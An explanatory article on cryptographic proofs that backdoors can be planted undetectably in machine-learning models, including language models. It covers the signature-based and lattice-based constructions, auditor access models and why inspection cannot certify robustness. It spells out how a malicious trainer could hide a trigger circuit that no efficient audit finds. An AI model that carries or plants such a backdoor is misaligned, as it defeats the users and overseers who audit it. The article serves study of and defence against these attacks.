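# Undetectable backdoors in machine-learning models: the cryptographic proofs and their limits

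## Backdoors, untrusted trainers and the cryptography the proofs use

In machine learning, a backdoor is a hidden mechanism in a model that lets whoever holds a secret change the model's output on inputs of their choice. Backdoors are a worry because people often use models that someone else trained. Since 2022, cryptographers have proved that a trainer can hide a backdoor in some kinds of model so well that no inspection of feasible length will find it, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as they appear to be.

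*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gave the founding proofs. It begins with the example of a bank that pays an outside company, "Snoogle", to make a program that decides loan applications. The program reads a customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount, and answers approve or deny. The bank tests it on held-out applications, finds that it decides well, and puts it to use. But Snoogle has built in a way to get any application approved by slightly changing its details, for instance the last digits of the amount. Snoogle might sell a "profile-cleaning" service that tells a customer to ask for $20,013 instead of $20,000. Snoogle is the malicious trainer and the bank is the auditor. The secret recipe for altering applications is the backdoor key, and an altered application is a trigger.

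### What the bank can test

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units. Each unit combines signals from the previous layer and passes on a result. Each connection between units has a number called its weight, and the weights determine how the network behaves. During training, the trainer's software goes through many labelled examples and adjusts the weights until the network's answers match the labels.

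That search starts from random weights, usually drawn from the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution, because networks without this randomness tend to get stuck in poor configurations (Quanta Magazine, *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors*). The order of the examples is often random too. A trainer can tamper with both. In *Lecture 16*, notes from an MIT course, Vaikuntanathan, Choi and Wu (2026) list the training randomness among the things an attacker may modify, along with the data (tampering with the data alone is called poisoning), the training program and the finished model. They add that maliciously reordering the examples may be enough to make a model perform badly.

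Customers outsource training because they lack computing power or expertise, and the reason affects what they can check. A bank with no machine-learning staff can only run inputs through the finished model and look at the answers. A bank that has the staff but lacks the computing power can specify the type of network and the training procedure, then inspect every weight in the model it receives.

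Neither bank learns much about a backdoor from accuracy on held-out data. That test estimates the average error over the applications the bank expects to receive, and rare inputs hardly affect an average. If a fraction *p* of ordinary applications would set off the backdoor by chance, then *n* random tests all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the bank needs on the order of 1/*p* tests for a fair chance of finding it. With *p* at one in a billion, ten thousand tests have about a one in a hundred thousand chance of finding it. The malicious trainer chooses *p*, and with cryptographic tools can make it far smaller than that. Snoogle can report the model's accuracy truthfully, because the model performs as promised on the applications that normally come in.

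### Planted backdoors and natural adversarial examples

The bank could go further and look for small changes to an input that flip the model's decision. It would quite likely find some even in an honestly trained model, where nobody planted a weakness. An input that someone has altered slightly to make a model get it wrong is called an adversarial example.

Vaikuntanathan and colleagues give a geometric reason to expect such weaknesses. If inputs are strings of *n* independent coin tosses and a classifier is wrong on 1 per cent of them, an inequality proved by Michel Talagrand implies that the share of inputs more than *b* bit-flips from the nearest misclassified input is at most e^(−*b*²/*n*) divided by 0.01. For ten thousand bits and *b* = 300, this bound is just over 1 per cent, so nearly 99 per cent of inputs are within 300 flips, or 3 per cent of their length, of a misclassified input.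 The argument covers only almost all inputs, and it assumes that the bits are independent, which is not true of real loan applications. It makes adversarial examples plausible in high dimensions but does not prove that any given model has them.

A planted backdoor differs from a natural adversarial example, though their effects on a single application may look the same. Anyone who searches may find a natural adversarial example, but using the backdoor requires a key that the malicious trainer keeps. The backdoor also needs a much smaller change to the input. For an input with *d* coordinates, Goldwasser and colleagues give a distance of about √*d* for natural adversarial examples and about *d*^ε for their backdoor, for some small ε above zero. A proof that the training run was honest does not rule out a backdoor if it leaves the random numbers unchecked.

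Suppose a training method produces models with no adversarial examples. If a malicious trainer can undetectably backdoor that method, they can produce a second model in which every input has an adversarial example, and no efficient test can distinguish it from the robust one. Any efficient procedure that certifies the robust model by inspection alone would also certify the backdoored one. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore call undetectable backdoors a significant roadblock to certifying robustness, for future training methods as well as existing ones.

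### Why cryptographers wanted proofs

Researchers were building and detecting backdoors well before the proofs appeared. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained networks, including a handwritten-digit classifier, that performed very well on the user's validation samples but misbehaved on inputs the attacker chose. Others then built detectors, some of which looked for statistical traces of the tampering, and attackers responded with backdoors that evaded the detectors. Goldwasser and colleagues describe these exchanges as "cat-and-mouse games".

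A new detector may catch a backdoor that evades every existing one. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, for instance, planted backdoors by editing networks by hand and claimed that these introduced no artefacts. Goldwasser and colleagues object that this claim was based on evading the defences available at the time, without a definition of an artefact. Vaikuntanathan, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, told Quanta Magazine that the field reminded him of cryptography in the 1950s and 1960s, when people built systems that worked but had no theory of why they were secure.

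### What a cryptographic proof establishes

Cryptographers claim that an attack would take too long or would almost never succeed, not that it is impossible. They define "too long" and "almost never" exactly.

Every scheme has a size, *n*, which can be thought of as the length of the key. An algorithm is efficient, or runs in polynomial time, if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*⁵. A probability is negligible if, as *n* grows, it eventually drops below 1/*n*, 1/*n*² and one over every other fixed power of *n*. The chance of guessing an *n*-bit key in one try, 2⁻ⁿ, is negligible. Repeated tries leave an efficient attacker's chance negligible, because the attacker can make only a polynomial number of them, and a negligible probability multiplied by a polynomial is still negligible. For a 128-bit key, 128³ guesses (about two million) succeed with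 probability about 2⁻¹⁰⁷.

A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to reverse. The usual candidate is multiplication of two large primes. A computer can multiply them quickly, but no efficient method is known for recovering the primes from the product on an ordinary computer. "Hard" here means that any efficient algorithm has at most a negligible probability of reversing the function on a random case.

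By 1990 cryptographers had shown that any one-way function is enough to build digital signatures. A signature scheme consists of three algorithms. The first generates a secret signing key and a public verification key. The second uses the signing key to compute a signature for a message. The third uses the public key to accept or reject a purported signature on a message. To be secure, the scheme must leave attackers only a negligible chance of producing a valid message and signature that the signer did not supply, even if they can request signatures on as many messages of their choice as time allows. Goldwasser and two colleagues published the first scheme with a proof of this kind in 1988. Signatures are useful to a malicious trainer because anyone can recognise a valid message and signature, but nobody can feasibly produce a new one without the signing key.

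A proof by reduction can show that detecting a backdoor is at least as hard as solving such a problem. Suppose there are two sources of random numbers, an ordinary one and one with a faint hidden pattern, and experts believe that no efficient algorithm can tell which source produced a given list. An honest trainer uses the ordinary source. A malicious trainer uses the patterned source and keeps the pattern as the backdoor key. If an efficient auditor could tell the two trainers' models apart, anyone with a list from an unknown source could use it to train a model, show the model to the auditor, and use the auditor's answer to identify the source. Because training is also efficient, this procedure would be an efficient way to tell the sources apart, which experts believe does not exist. The procedure would beat chance by the same margin as the auditor.

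So whoever detects the backdoor could also solve the hard problem. This conclusion covers every efficient auditor, including those using methods nobody has thought of yet, which testing attacks against detectors could never establish. It doesn't apply if the auditor has unlimited time or if the hard problem turns out to be easy.

### Lattice problems and the trust in them

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would settle whether P equals NP, a question that has been open for half a century. Cryptographers therefore pick particular problems and assume that they are hard. For the backdoors that stay undetectable even to someone who reads every weight, the most important of these problems concern lattices.

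A lattice is an infinite set of regularly spaced points. Quanta Magazine's *Celebrated Cryptography Algorithm Gets an Upgrade* (2023) gives a small example: start with the vectors [3, 2] and [1, 4] and take every point you can reach by adding and subtracting copies of them. The starting vectors are called a basis, and each lattice has infinitely many bases. In this example, subtracting one vector from the other gives [2, −2], which is shorter than both, and finding the shortest vector in two dimensions is about that easy. In hundreds of dimensions, starting from a basis of long vectors at awkward angles, no known efficient algorithm reliably gets close to the shortest vector. The LLL algorithm of 1982 and its many descendants turn bad bases into better ones, and researchers have used them to break some cryptosystems.

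Goldwasser and colleagues state their lattice assumption as a numbered hypothesis. It holds that at least one of two problems is beyond any polynomial-time algorithm, even on a quantum computer:

- **GapSVP:** given a lattice and a length *l*, decide whether the shortest vector is shorter than *l* or at least α times as long, where α is a fixed power of the dimension.
- **SIVP:** find a full set of independent lattice vectors, each within such a factor of the shortest possible.

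Cryptographers trust that learning with errors, the problem of recovering a secret from many slightly wrong linear equations, is hard partly because attacks on it have long failed. They also have reductions that address a common risk in cryptography, which is that the random instances a cryptosystem uses can be easy even when the problem's hardest instances are not. An efficient solver for random instances of learning with errors would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for finding short vectors in every lattice, including the hardest. An efficient solver for the continuous version of the problem, on which Goldwasser and colleagues build, would have the same consequence.

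The link still depends on an assumption. In a 2026 post on the cr.yp.to blog, a critic points out that a paper claiming "very strong hardness guarantees" for a relative of learning with errors assumes in its proof that problems on ideal lattices are hard. Ideal lattices have extra algebraic structure, and the critic believes no expert would now rely on their hardness.

Claimed breaks of the general assumption have not held up so far. In 2024 Yilei Chen of Tsinghua University announced a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for learning with errors, then reported that other scientists had found a bug in it (The Quantum Insider, *Scientists Spot Mistake in Proposed PQC-Cracking Algorithm*, 2024). In *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis*, Schneier asked how different his essay would have been if nobody had found the mistake yet. Simon's *A Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for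 the Dihedral Coset Problem* (2026) made a claim that would also imply a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for learning with errors. Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry responded with a no-go result, Simon posted a revised draft in October, and the claim is in dispute.

A more serious result came in November 2026, when the AI company Anthropic released a quantum algorithm against module lattices, another structured family, which underlies current encryption standards. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, the algorithm's running time for lattices of fixed rank is *n* raised to a multiple of log *n*. This grows faster than any polynomial, but security still increases much more slowly with *n* than cryptographers had believed. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography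 results*, notes that the standards use structures of degree 256, 512 or 1,024, and the attack helps only at far larger sizes.

The distinction between families of lattices is decisive for backdoors because the hypothesis of Goldwasser and colleagues concerns arbitrary lattices, which have no special structure to exploit. Anthropic reported no better attack on unstructured lattices, and CIRG counts this, along with other findings in the same release, as meaningful evidence in their favour. In NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), Vaikuntanathan said that attempts like this with the best AI models are the only thing that would make people trust cryptography more. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, was less comfortable and spoke of "enormous volatility for cryptography".

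In October 2026, OpenAI claimed to have refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how slowly computers must solve certain logic puzzles. The claimed algorithm does not contradict the assumption behind the backdoor proofs, which is only that no polynomial-time algorithm exists. It is faster than exponential but not polynomial, as Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* (2026) stresses. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on any input that could fit in a computer's memory.

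Some of the backdoor results would still hold even if lattice cryptography were completely broken. The construction that uses digital signatures requires only that some one-way function exists, so a malicious trainer could switch to a signature scheme that is not based on lattices.

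## What it means for a backdoor to be undetectable

A hardness assumption can only support an exact statement, and before 2022 nobody had given a precise definition of a hidden backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues wrote one for classifiers that give one of two answers, +1 or −1, which for the bank would be approve and deny. It uses three efficient algorithms:

- Train is the honest training algorithm. It draws labelled examples from a data distribution *D* and returns a classifier *h*.
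- Backdoor is what the malicious trainer runs instead. It draws examples from the same distribution and returns a classifier *h̃* together with a backdoor key.
- Activate takes an input *x* and the backdoor key, and returns an altered input *x*′.

The altered input *x*′ must be within a fixed distance γ of the original input *x*, so ‖*x* − *x*′‖ ≤ γ, and it must flip the answer, so *h̃*(*x*′) = −*h̃*(*x*). Both conditions must hold for every *x* in a stated set of inputs, which may be all of them. In the loan example, *x* is the application for $20,000 and *x*′ is the one for $20,013. In a similar definition for models that output a number between −1 and 1, the key-holder picks either end of the range and must bring the output close to it.

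These two conditions do not require the backdoor to be hidden. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that checks the last bits of its input for a password and, if the password is there, gives whatever answer the neighbouring bits specify. The model meets both conditions, but anyone who reads its code can see the password and use it.

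### The inequality

A backdoor is undetectable with respect to Train if no efficient auditor can tell Backdoor's models from Train's. Let *A* be an auditor who examines one model and outputs 1 for "backdoored" or 0 for "clean". Then for every data distribution and every efficient *A*,

|Pr[*A*(*h*) = 1] − Pr[*A*(*h̃*) = 1]| ≤ *n*^(−ω(1))

The first probability is the auditor's false-alarm rate, the chance of flagging a model from Train. The second is the chance of flagging a model from Backdoor. The right-hand side denotes a negligible quantity. So an auditor who flags 90 per cent of backdoored models must also flag 90 per cent of honest ones, give or take a negligible amount. Both probabilities are taken over every random choice: the training examples, the trainer's random numbers, the backdoor key and any randomness the auditor uses.

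Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) describe the same idea as a guessing game in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*. A referee tosses a fair coin to decide whether to give the auditor a clean model or a backdoored one, and the auditor guesses which it is. The auditor's advantage is |2 × Pr[correct guess] − 1|, which is 0 for blind guessing and 1 for an auditor who is always right. This advantage equals the left-hand side of the inequality above. The auditor may know everything about the attack except the attacker's random choices, the trigger and the answer the trigger is meant to produce.

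Choudhary and colleagues require only that the advantage shrink towards zero as the model grows, which is weaker than requiring it to be negligible. An advantage of 1/√*n*, for example, meets their requirement but is not negligible. At *n* = 10,000 it is 1 per cent, and an auditor who could examine tens of thousands of independently made models from one trainer could tell fairly reliably whether that trainer inserts backdoors.

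The inequality also requires the malicious trainer's model to be about as accurate as an honestly trained one, since otherwise an auditor could tell the two apart by measuring accuracy. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that inputs have more than *n* bits, so the guarantee cannot be strong for a form with only a few dozen bits.

### What the auditor can look at

The definition has three versions, which differ in the auditor's access to the model. (In much of the literature on attacks, "black-box" and "white-box" describe the attacker's access. Here they describe the auditor's.)

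A backdoor is black-box undetectable if the inequality holds for auditors who can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. The bank with no machine-learning staff is one such auditor.

A backdoor is white-box undetectable if the inequality holds even for auditors who have a complete description of the model, which for a neural network includes every weight and connection. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) also includes the training data in what the auditor sees. White-box undetectability is the stronger guarantee because an auditor with the weights can run the model on any input, and so can do everything a black-box auditor can.

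The weakest version, statistic-access undetectability, concerns auditors who see only averages over the data. It has two parameters, a family *Q* of statistics and a tolerance ε. For every statistic *q* in the family,

|E[*q*(*h*(*X*), *Y*)] − E[*q*(*h̃*(*X*), *Y*)]| ≤ ε

where *X* is a random input from *D*, *Y* is its correct label and E is the average. If *q* is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the average is the model's error rate. A regulator who sees only published error rates has this kind of access. Goldwasser and colleagues include this version for completeness, and their constructions meet the stronger ones.

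Goldwasser and colleagues proved black-box undetectability for every training method, but white-box undetectability only for particular ones. Kalavasis and colleagues doubt that anyone could achieve white-box undetectability for arbitrary training methods.

### The choice of baseline

Undetectability is always relative to Train, the honest training process. The auditor has one model, knows how Train works, and must judge whether Train produced the model. The auditor has no clean copy of the model to compare it with. Having one would make the test different and much easier.

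Two extreme cases show how much depends on Train. Suppose Train used no random numbers and the auditor had the training data. Only one honest model would exist, and the auditor could detect any tampering with the weights by rerunning Train, using as much computation as the original training, and comparing the two models weight by weight. Now suppose Train runs Backdoor and discards the key. Train and Backdoor then produce models with the same distribution, so the backdoor is perfectly undetectable, but the result is worthless because every "honest" model contains the mechanism too. A proof of undetectability therefore matters only if honest trainers might really use the Train it assumes.

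Goldwasser and colleagues apply this standard to earlier work by Moitra, Mossel and Sandon, who showed how to make a model that fits its training data perfectly, mislabels everything else, and is still indistinguishable from one that works. That model is an obfuscated program, meaning that its maker has rewritten the code to be very hard to understand without changing what it does. Ordinary training does not produce obfuscated programs, so Goldwasser and colleagues do not count the model as undetectable.

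Kalavasis and colleagues use obfuscated honest models as their baseline. In their "honest obfuscated pipeline", a company trains a model and then obfuscates it before release to protect its trade secrets and training data. They assume a powerful form called indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the obfuscated versions of two programs with the same size and behaviour. They prove that a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor that is white-box undetectable relative to this baseline, whatever the training method. The same model would stand out immediately among ordinarily trained models because it is obfuscated.

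Choudhary and colleagues consider an attacker who starts from a network that someone has already trained. Nobody can write down the probability distribution of such a network's weights, so they construct a baseline by adding a little random noise to the trained weights. Provided no input is too close to the original model's decision boundary, every noisy copy gives the same answers as the original, and so is clean if the original was. They prove, under a standard hardness assumption, that no efficient auditor can reliably tell the backdoored model from a noisy clean one.

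The proof compares backdoored models with clean models that have a certain kind of noise in their weights, not with models as trainers normally release them. One defense of this comparison is that it doesn't matter whether any real training process produces such noisy models, because a detector that flags a clean model has made a mistake. This is a good argument about detectors that must decide whether a backdoor is present. But the proof does not rule out a cautious buyer refusing every model with that kind of noise and accepting the false alarms.

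### Non-replicability

Besides the bank, Snoogle has to worry about competitors, because a customer who buys one altered application may be able to work out how to alter others. A backdoor that prevents this is non-replicable, which is a separate property from undetectability.

The definition compares two attackers who lack the backdoor key. One has the model and can request altered versions of as many inputs as time allows. The other has only the model. Each tries to produce two inputs within distance γ of each other that the model classifies differently. The backdoor is non-replicable if, for every efficient attacker with examples, some efficient attacker without them does almost as well:

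Pr[success with examples] − Pr[success without examples] ≤ *n*^(−ω(1))

The attacker with examples is not allowed to reuse an altered input as the second member of the pair. Otherwise the task would be trivial, because the attacker could take an altered input, find a nearby point that still gets the original answer, and present the two as a new pair.

The comparison isolates what the attacker gains from seeing the backdoor in use. A simpler definition would require that nobody without the key can produce a new adversarial example, but many models have natural adversarial examples that anyone can find, and no backdoor in such a model could meet that requirement.

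A backdoor can be white-box undetectable or non-replicable without being both. In the white-box undetectable backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues built for one family of networks, the Activate algorithm adds the same key to every input. Anyone who has both an original input and its altered version can subtract one from the other to recover the key. Their signature-based backdoor is non-replicable, but an auditor who reads the code may find it. They left open whether a natural training method could have a backdoor with both properties. Kalavasis and colleagues later built one, but only for models that the honest trainer would also have obfuscated.

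### Four claims that undetectability can suggest

It is easy to read more into "undetectable" than the definition contains. These are four different claims:

- nobody can tell that the model has a backdoor;
- nobody without the key can find a trigger;
- nobody can recognise a trigger when someone submits it;
- nobody can remove the backdoor.

Undetectability means only that an auditor cannot tell whether a model has a backdoor. The auditor in the definition examines the model before use, without seeing any triggers, and does not try to repair it. The definition limits the distance between an input *x* and its altered version *x*′, but it does not require *x*′ to look ordinary, so a filter could still catch an altered input that is strange enough.

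Suppose Snoogle builds a model that checks each input for a valid digital signature and, when it finds one, gives the answer that the signer wants. If Snoogle doesn't disguise the check, anyone who reads the code can tell that the model has a backdoor. These readers still can't find a trigger, because they would have to forge a signature. But they can recognise a trigger when it arrives by running the check themselves, which takes only the public verification key, and they can remove the backdoor by deleting the check. Of the four claims, only the one about finding triggers is true for them. A bank that can only query the model can't even tell that the check is there.

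Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, report a weakness in one of the white-box backdoors from 2022, the one based on lattice problems. An efficient attacker without the key can do better at changing the model's answers than the malicious trainer can with it. The proof of undetectability holds, because auditors still cannot tell the backdoored models from honest ones. The paper credits Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with observing the weakness.

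If such attacks nearly always succeed, the backdoor meets the definition of non-replicable even though a single example gives away the key, because attackers without examples already do as well as attackers with them. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore also require that the key-holder be able to do something outsiders cannot, and they measure this gap as the backdoor's strength.

In practice, searching for triggers can also mislead an auditor. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) reports experiments in which a conventional planted backdoor made a model assign triggered images to one class. A standard attack, which adjusts an image step by step to make the model wrong, often succeeded, but the wrong answers did not favour the backdoor's class. An auditor looking for one unusually common wrong answer would have missed the backdoor. Even if the attack is steered towards that class,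 success does not prove that there is a backdoor, because the change may exploit an unrelated weakness.

The obfuscated models of Kalavasis and colleagues are a third case, in which the honest version is also unreadable. Nobody can tell that the model has a backdoor, and seeing triggers does not help anyone make new ones. Nobody can find the signature check in the scrambled code, so the easy ways of recognising triggers and removing the check no longer work, but this does not prove that other ways are impossible. The bank can simply refuse obfuscated models. Honest suppliers would then have to deliver readable ones, and an obfuscated model would be suspicious in itself.

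A backdoor can be removed without first being detected. In *Backdoors in ML*, their notes from an MIT lecture, Alam and Saalmann (2026) compare this to washing one's hands without knowing whether there are germs on them. Discarding the model and having someone trustworthy train another always works, but it is the crudest method, and a useful one has to take much less effort. Alam and Saalmann describe some that do for certain kinds of data.

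### Why inspection cannot certify robustness

Suppose a robust training method produces models with no adversarial examples within distance γ, and a malicious trainer has an undetectable backdoor for this method that gives every input an adversarial example within that distance. Undetectability then implies that outsiders cannot find triggers.

If a backdoor is undetectable, nobody with the auditor's access to the model can efficiently find the adversarial examples it creates. Anyone can check a candidate by running the model on the original input and the altered one. On an honest model, the search would always fail because there are no such examples to find. If it succeeded on backdoored models with more than negligible probability, it would reveal the backdoor, which contradicts undetectability. This argument covers outsiders who have never seen a trigger. To protect against those who have,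 the backdoor must also be non-replicable.

The inequality also shows how often a robustness certificate would be wrong. Suppose an efficient procedure *C* inspects a model and either certifies it as robust or declines to, and that it certifies a model from Train with probability *p*. Because the backdoor is undetectable, *C* also certifies a model from Backdoor with probability at least *p* minus a negligible amount, and all of those certificates are false. *C* can avoid false certificates only if *p* is negligible, which means declining to certify almost every model from Train. Certifying one input at a time does not help, because every input to the backdoored model has an adversarial example.

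How much undetectability rules out depends on which backdoors exist. The signature-based backdoor works with any training method, so if one-way functions exist, no efficient procedure that only queries a model can certify its robustness against input changes large enough to hold a signature. A procedure that reads the model's code might find the signature check and withhold certification.

To defeat procedures that read the weights, a malicious trainer needs a white-box undetectable backdoor for a robust training method. The lattice-based backdoor from 2022 may not qualify. Bogdanov and colleagues report that outsiders can fool the backdoored models. If they are right, the same attack must also work on the honest models, because otherwise it would distinguish the two. The honest models would then have no robustness to certify. The obfuscated pipeline is a better example. Obfuscation doesn't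 change a model's behaviour, so a robust model stays robust once obfuscated, and no efficient inspection can distinguish it from a backdoored one.

The argument applies only to certificates that come from inspecting the finished model. It does not cover a proof that the trainer ran the agreed program with properly random numbers, or a guarantee about a modified version of the model, such as one that averages its answers over many noisy copies of each input.

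Conversely, if an efficient check of the weights can certify without mistakes that a training method's models are robust to input changes up to distance γ, then that method has no white-box undetectable backdoor that works within γ on every input. Some training methods limit how much a network's output can change when its input changes, and Bogdanov and colleagues note that such a limit mathematically certifies robustness.

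## Backdoors that testing cannot find: the digital-signature construction

To build the backdoor that works with every training method, Goldwasser and colleagues leave the trained classifier unchanged and attach a circuit that checks each input for a secret condition. When an input meets the condition, the circuit's output replaces the classifier's. Planting the backdoor requires neither the training data nor any influence over training, so a reseller or hosting company that handles the finished model could do it too.

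### The checksum version

Goldwasser and colleagues start with a simple version that uses no cryptography. The input is a list of *d* numbers. The malicious trainer divides the positions in the list into *n* groups, where *n* might be 2,048 and *d* is much larger, and draws one secret random bit for each group. The circuit counts the non-negative numbers in each group and records 1 if the count is odd and 0 if it is even. The condition holds if every group's result matches its secret bit.

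Each group matches by chance half the time, so any given input meets the condition with probability 2⁻ⁿ. But someone who knows the secret bits can make any input meet it by changing at most one sign per group. Suppose a group contains 0.2, −0.5 and 0.1, and its secret bit is 1. Two of the numbers are non-negative, which gives 0, so the key-holder changes 0.1 to −0.1 to get 1. The trainer also reserves one position for the answer, and when the condition holds, the model outputs the sign of the number there. A trigger therefore differs from the original input only in the signs of at most *n* + 1 numbers.

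A neural network can do all this. A unit that adds two bits and switches on when the sum reaches 2 computes a logical AND, and similar units compute OR and NOT. Any logic circuit therefore has an equivalent network of the same depth.

A tester who can only query the model has almost no chance of finding this backdoor. Each unsuccessful query rules out at most one of the 2ⁿ possible secrets, so *q* queries find the backdoor with probability at most *q*/2ⁿ. This bound needs no cryptographic assumption, so it holds even for a tester with unlimited computing power, as long as the number of queries is limited.

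The secret is easy to steal. The circuit contains the secret bits, so anyone who reads the code can use the backdoor. If the groups are consecutive blocks, an observer can also work out the secret bits from a single trigger by counting the non-negative numbers in each block. An observer who doesn't know the groups can find them by flipping two signs in the trigger at a time and checking whether it still works, which it does only if both positions are in the same group. Snoogle's first customer could therefore learn the secret and soon sell the same profile-cleaning service.

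### Replacing the checksum with a signature

The stronger version uses a digital signature as the secret condition. It treats the input as a string of bits in three parts, *x* = (*w*, *y*, σ). The last part, σ, is *n* bits long, enough for a signature. Before it comes a single bit *y*, and *w* is everything else. The malicious trainer generates a signing key and a verification key, keeps the signing key as the backdoor key, and puts the verification key in the model. If *h* is the clean model, the backdoored model *h̃* works like this:

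- if σ is a valid signature of (*w*, *y*), then *h̃*(*x*) = (−1)^*y*;
- otherwise, *h̃*(*x*) = *h*(*x*).

To get a loan approved, Snoogle sets *y* to 0, signs (*w*, *y*) and writes the signature over the last *n* bits. This changes at most *n* + 1 bits, so the input moves a Euclidean distance of at most √(*n* + 1).

The last digits of a loan amount are far too short to hold a digital signature. A compact modern signature takes 512 bits, so the application would need a longer field whose exact contents don't matter, such as an attached photograph. If the inputs are real numbers, the sign of each number can carry one bit of the signature.

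The signature must cover *y*, the part that selects the answer, as well as *w*. Otherwise, anyone with one trigger could create another by changing only *y*, without signing anything, as van Harskamp (2025) explains in *Implementing undetectable backdoor attacks in AI models*, a master's thesis at Radboud University.

### Why finding a difference means forging a signature

Suppose a tester can tell the backdoored model from the clean one, with advantage δ, by querying it. Someone who wants to forge a signature could use this tester as follows:

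1. The forger obtains a stranger's verification key, without the signing key.
2. The forger trains a clean model and attaches a verification routine containing the stranger's key. The signing key isn't needed for this.
3. The forger lets the tester query the combined model, and checks every query for a valid signature.
4. As soon as a query contains one, the forger stops and presents it. The stranger never signed it, so it is a forgery.

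The clean and backdoored models give identical answers to every query that lacks a valid signature. A tester can therefore tell them apart only by submitting a query with one, so a tester with advantage δ must do so with probability at least δ. The forger then succeeds at least that often. The forger trains one model, runs the tester and checks one signature per query, so it is efficient if the tester is. Since an efficient forger has only a negligible chance of success, δ must be negligible.

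The argument also works if the forger gives the tester the model's complete code, because the code contains only the public verification key. So even with the code, no efficient procedure can find an input on which the two models differ.

The theorem describes what happens as *n* grows, but an engineer has to pick a particular signature scheme. At the usual "128-bit" security level, each forgery attempt succeeds with probability of about 2⁻¹²⁸, or 1 in 3.4 × 10³⁸. A tester who submits a trillion queries a second for a century makes about 3.2 × 10²¹ attempts, and the chance that any of them succeeds is about 1 in 10¹⁷. These figures depend on the assumed security level, which cryptographers estimate from the best known attacks.

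A signature's length alone does not guarantee that level of security. Van Harskamp used RSA, an older scheme, with 128-byte signatures. These correspond to 1,024-bit keys, which cryptographers usually rate at only about 80 bits of security.

### What a customer can learn from triggers

The checksum version fails once a customer has seen a trigger. The signature version remains secure because buying triggers from Snoogle amounts to requesting signatures on chosen messages, and a secure scheme prevents the customer from using those signatures to forge one for a new input. The scheme must also prevent anyone from turning a valid signature into a different valid signature on the same message. Otherwise, the customer could make new triggers for an application that Snoogle had already signed.

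The customer might still use the triggers to learn something about the clean classifier and find a natural adversarial example. Goldwasser and colleagues rule out any advantage from this by showing that an outsider with no triggers can do just as well. The outsider generates a new pair of keys, puts the new verification key in a copy of the model, and runs the customer's method on the copy. Whenever the method needs a trigger, the outsider makes one with the new signing key. The method eventually returns two nearby inputs that the copy classifies differently. Unless the method has forged a signature, neither input has a valid one, so the clean classifier produced both outputs. The original model contains the same classifier and will give the same two outputs.

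This reasoning works only if the definition bans old triggers from both positions in the pair. Read literally, the published definition bans them only from the second position, so an attacker could submit an old trigger followed by the original application. Extending the ban to the first position fixes this without changing the construction.

Even if a backdoor is non-replicable, anyone can resubmit an exact copy of a trigger. But the signature covers the rest of the application, so the copy only helps the person whose details are in it.

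### What a reader of the weights can see

Someone who reads the weights may spot the verification circuit but still can't trigger the backdoor. In *Backdoors in ML Models*, Vaikuntanathan, Choi and Wu (2026) give a simple remedy, which is to overwrite the positions where a signature would go with zeros or random bits before the input reaches the model. The user must know those positions and be able to do without the information in them.

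How easily a reader would spot the circuit depends on the signature scheme. Goldwasser and colleagues show that for one lattice-based scheme, verification fits in a network of four layers. A message *m* and its signature σ are both strings of bits, and the signature is valid if it satisfies a set of equations

*m* · **A**ᵢ · σ = *c*ᵢ (mod *q*)

The matrices **A**ᵢ and the numbers *c*ᵢ make up the verification key, and "mod *q*" means that only the remainder after division by *q* counts. These equations would be easy to solve if σ could contain any numbers, but finding a solution made only of zeros and ones is a hard lattice problem. A forger can't even get close to satisfying all of them at once. The four layers do the following:

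1. Multiply each bit of the message by each bit of the signature.
2. For each equation, add up the relevant products, subtract *c*ᵢ to get a number *z*, and compute sin(π*z*/*q*), which is zero exactly when *z* is a multiple of *q*.
3. Output 1 for each equation where the sine is close enough to zero.
4. Output 1 if every equation passed.

This circuit adds no depth when it runs beside a classifier that already has four or more layers. It adds width, though, because its first layer needs a unit for every pairing of a message bit with a signature bit. A 256-bit message with a 10,000-bit signature, for example, would need 2.56 million units.

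Goldwasser and colleagues think such a network resembles a naturally trained one more than an arbitrary verification program does, but they could not turn this into a proof. An auditor might well ask why an ordinary image classifier contains sine units. Proving that the routine is hidden from such an auditor requires further tools, such as obfuscation.

van Harskamp considered the lattice scheme and decided against it, because nobody had implemented it and its speed and security in practice were unclear. The thesis instead uses a scheme called Unbalanced Oil and Vinegar, whose verification consists almost entirely of matrix operations, as a neural network's calculations do. Its signatures take 96 bytes. It also needs a hash function, which condenses a message of any length to a fixed size, so van Harskamp built one of those as a network too. The result is harder to spot than a separate piece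 of code, but there is no proof that an auditor would miss it.

Putting cryptography inside a network brings another difficulty, because security proofs for signatures assume that inputs are bits, while a network accepts any real numbers. In *Deep Neural Cryptography*, Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues (2026) studied networks that carry out encryption and found that the natural designs break when given numbers other than 0 and 1. Their attack on networks running AES-128, a standard cipher, succeeded every time.

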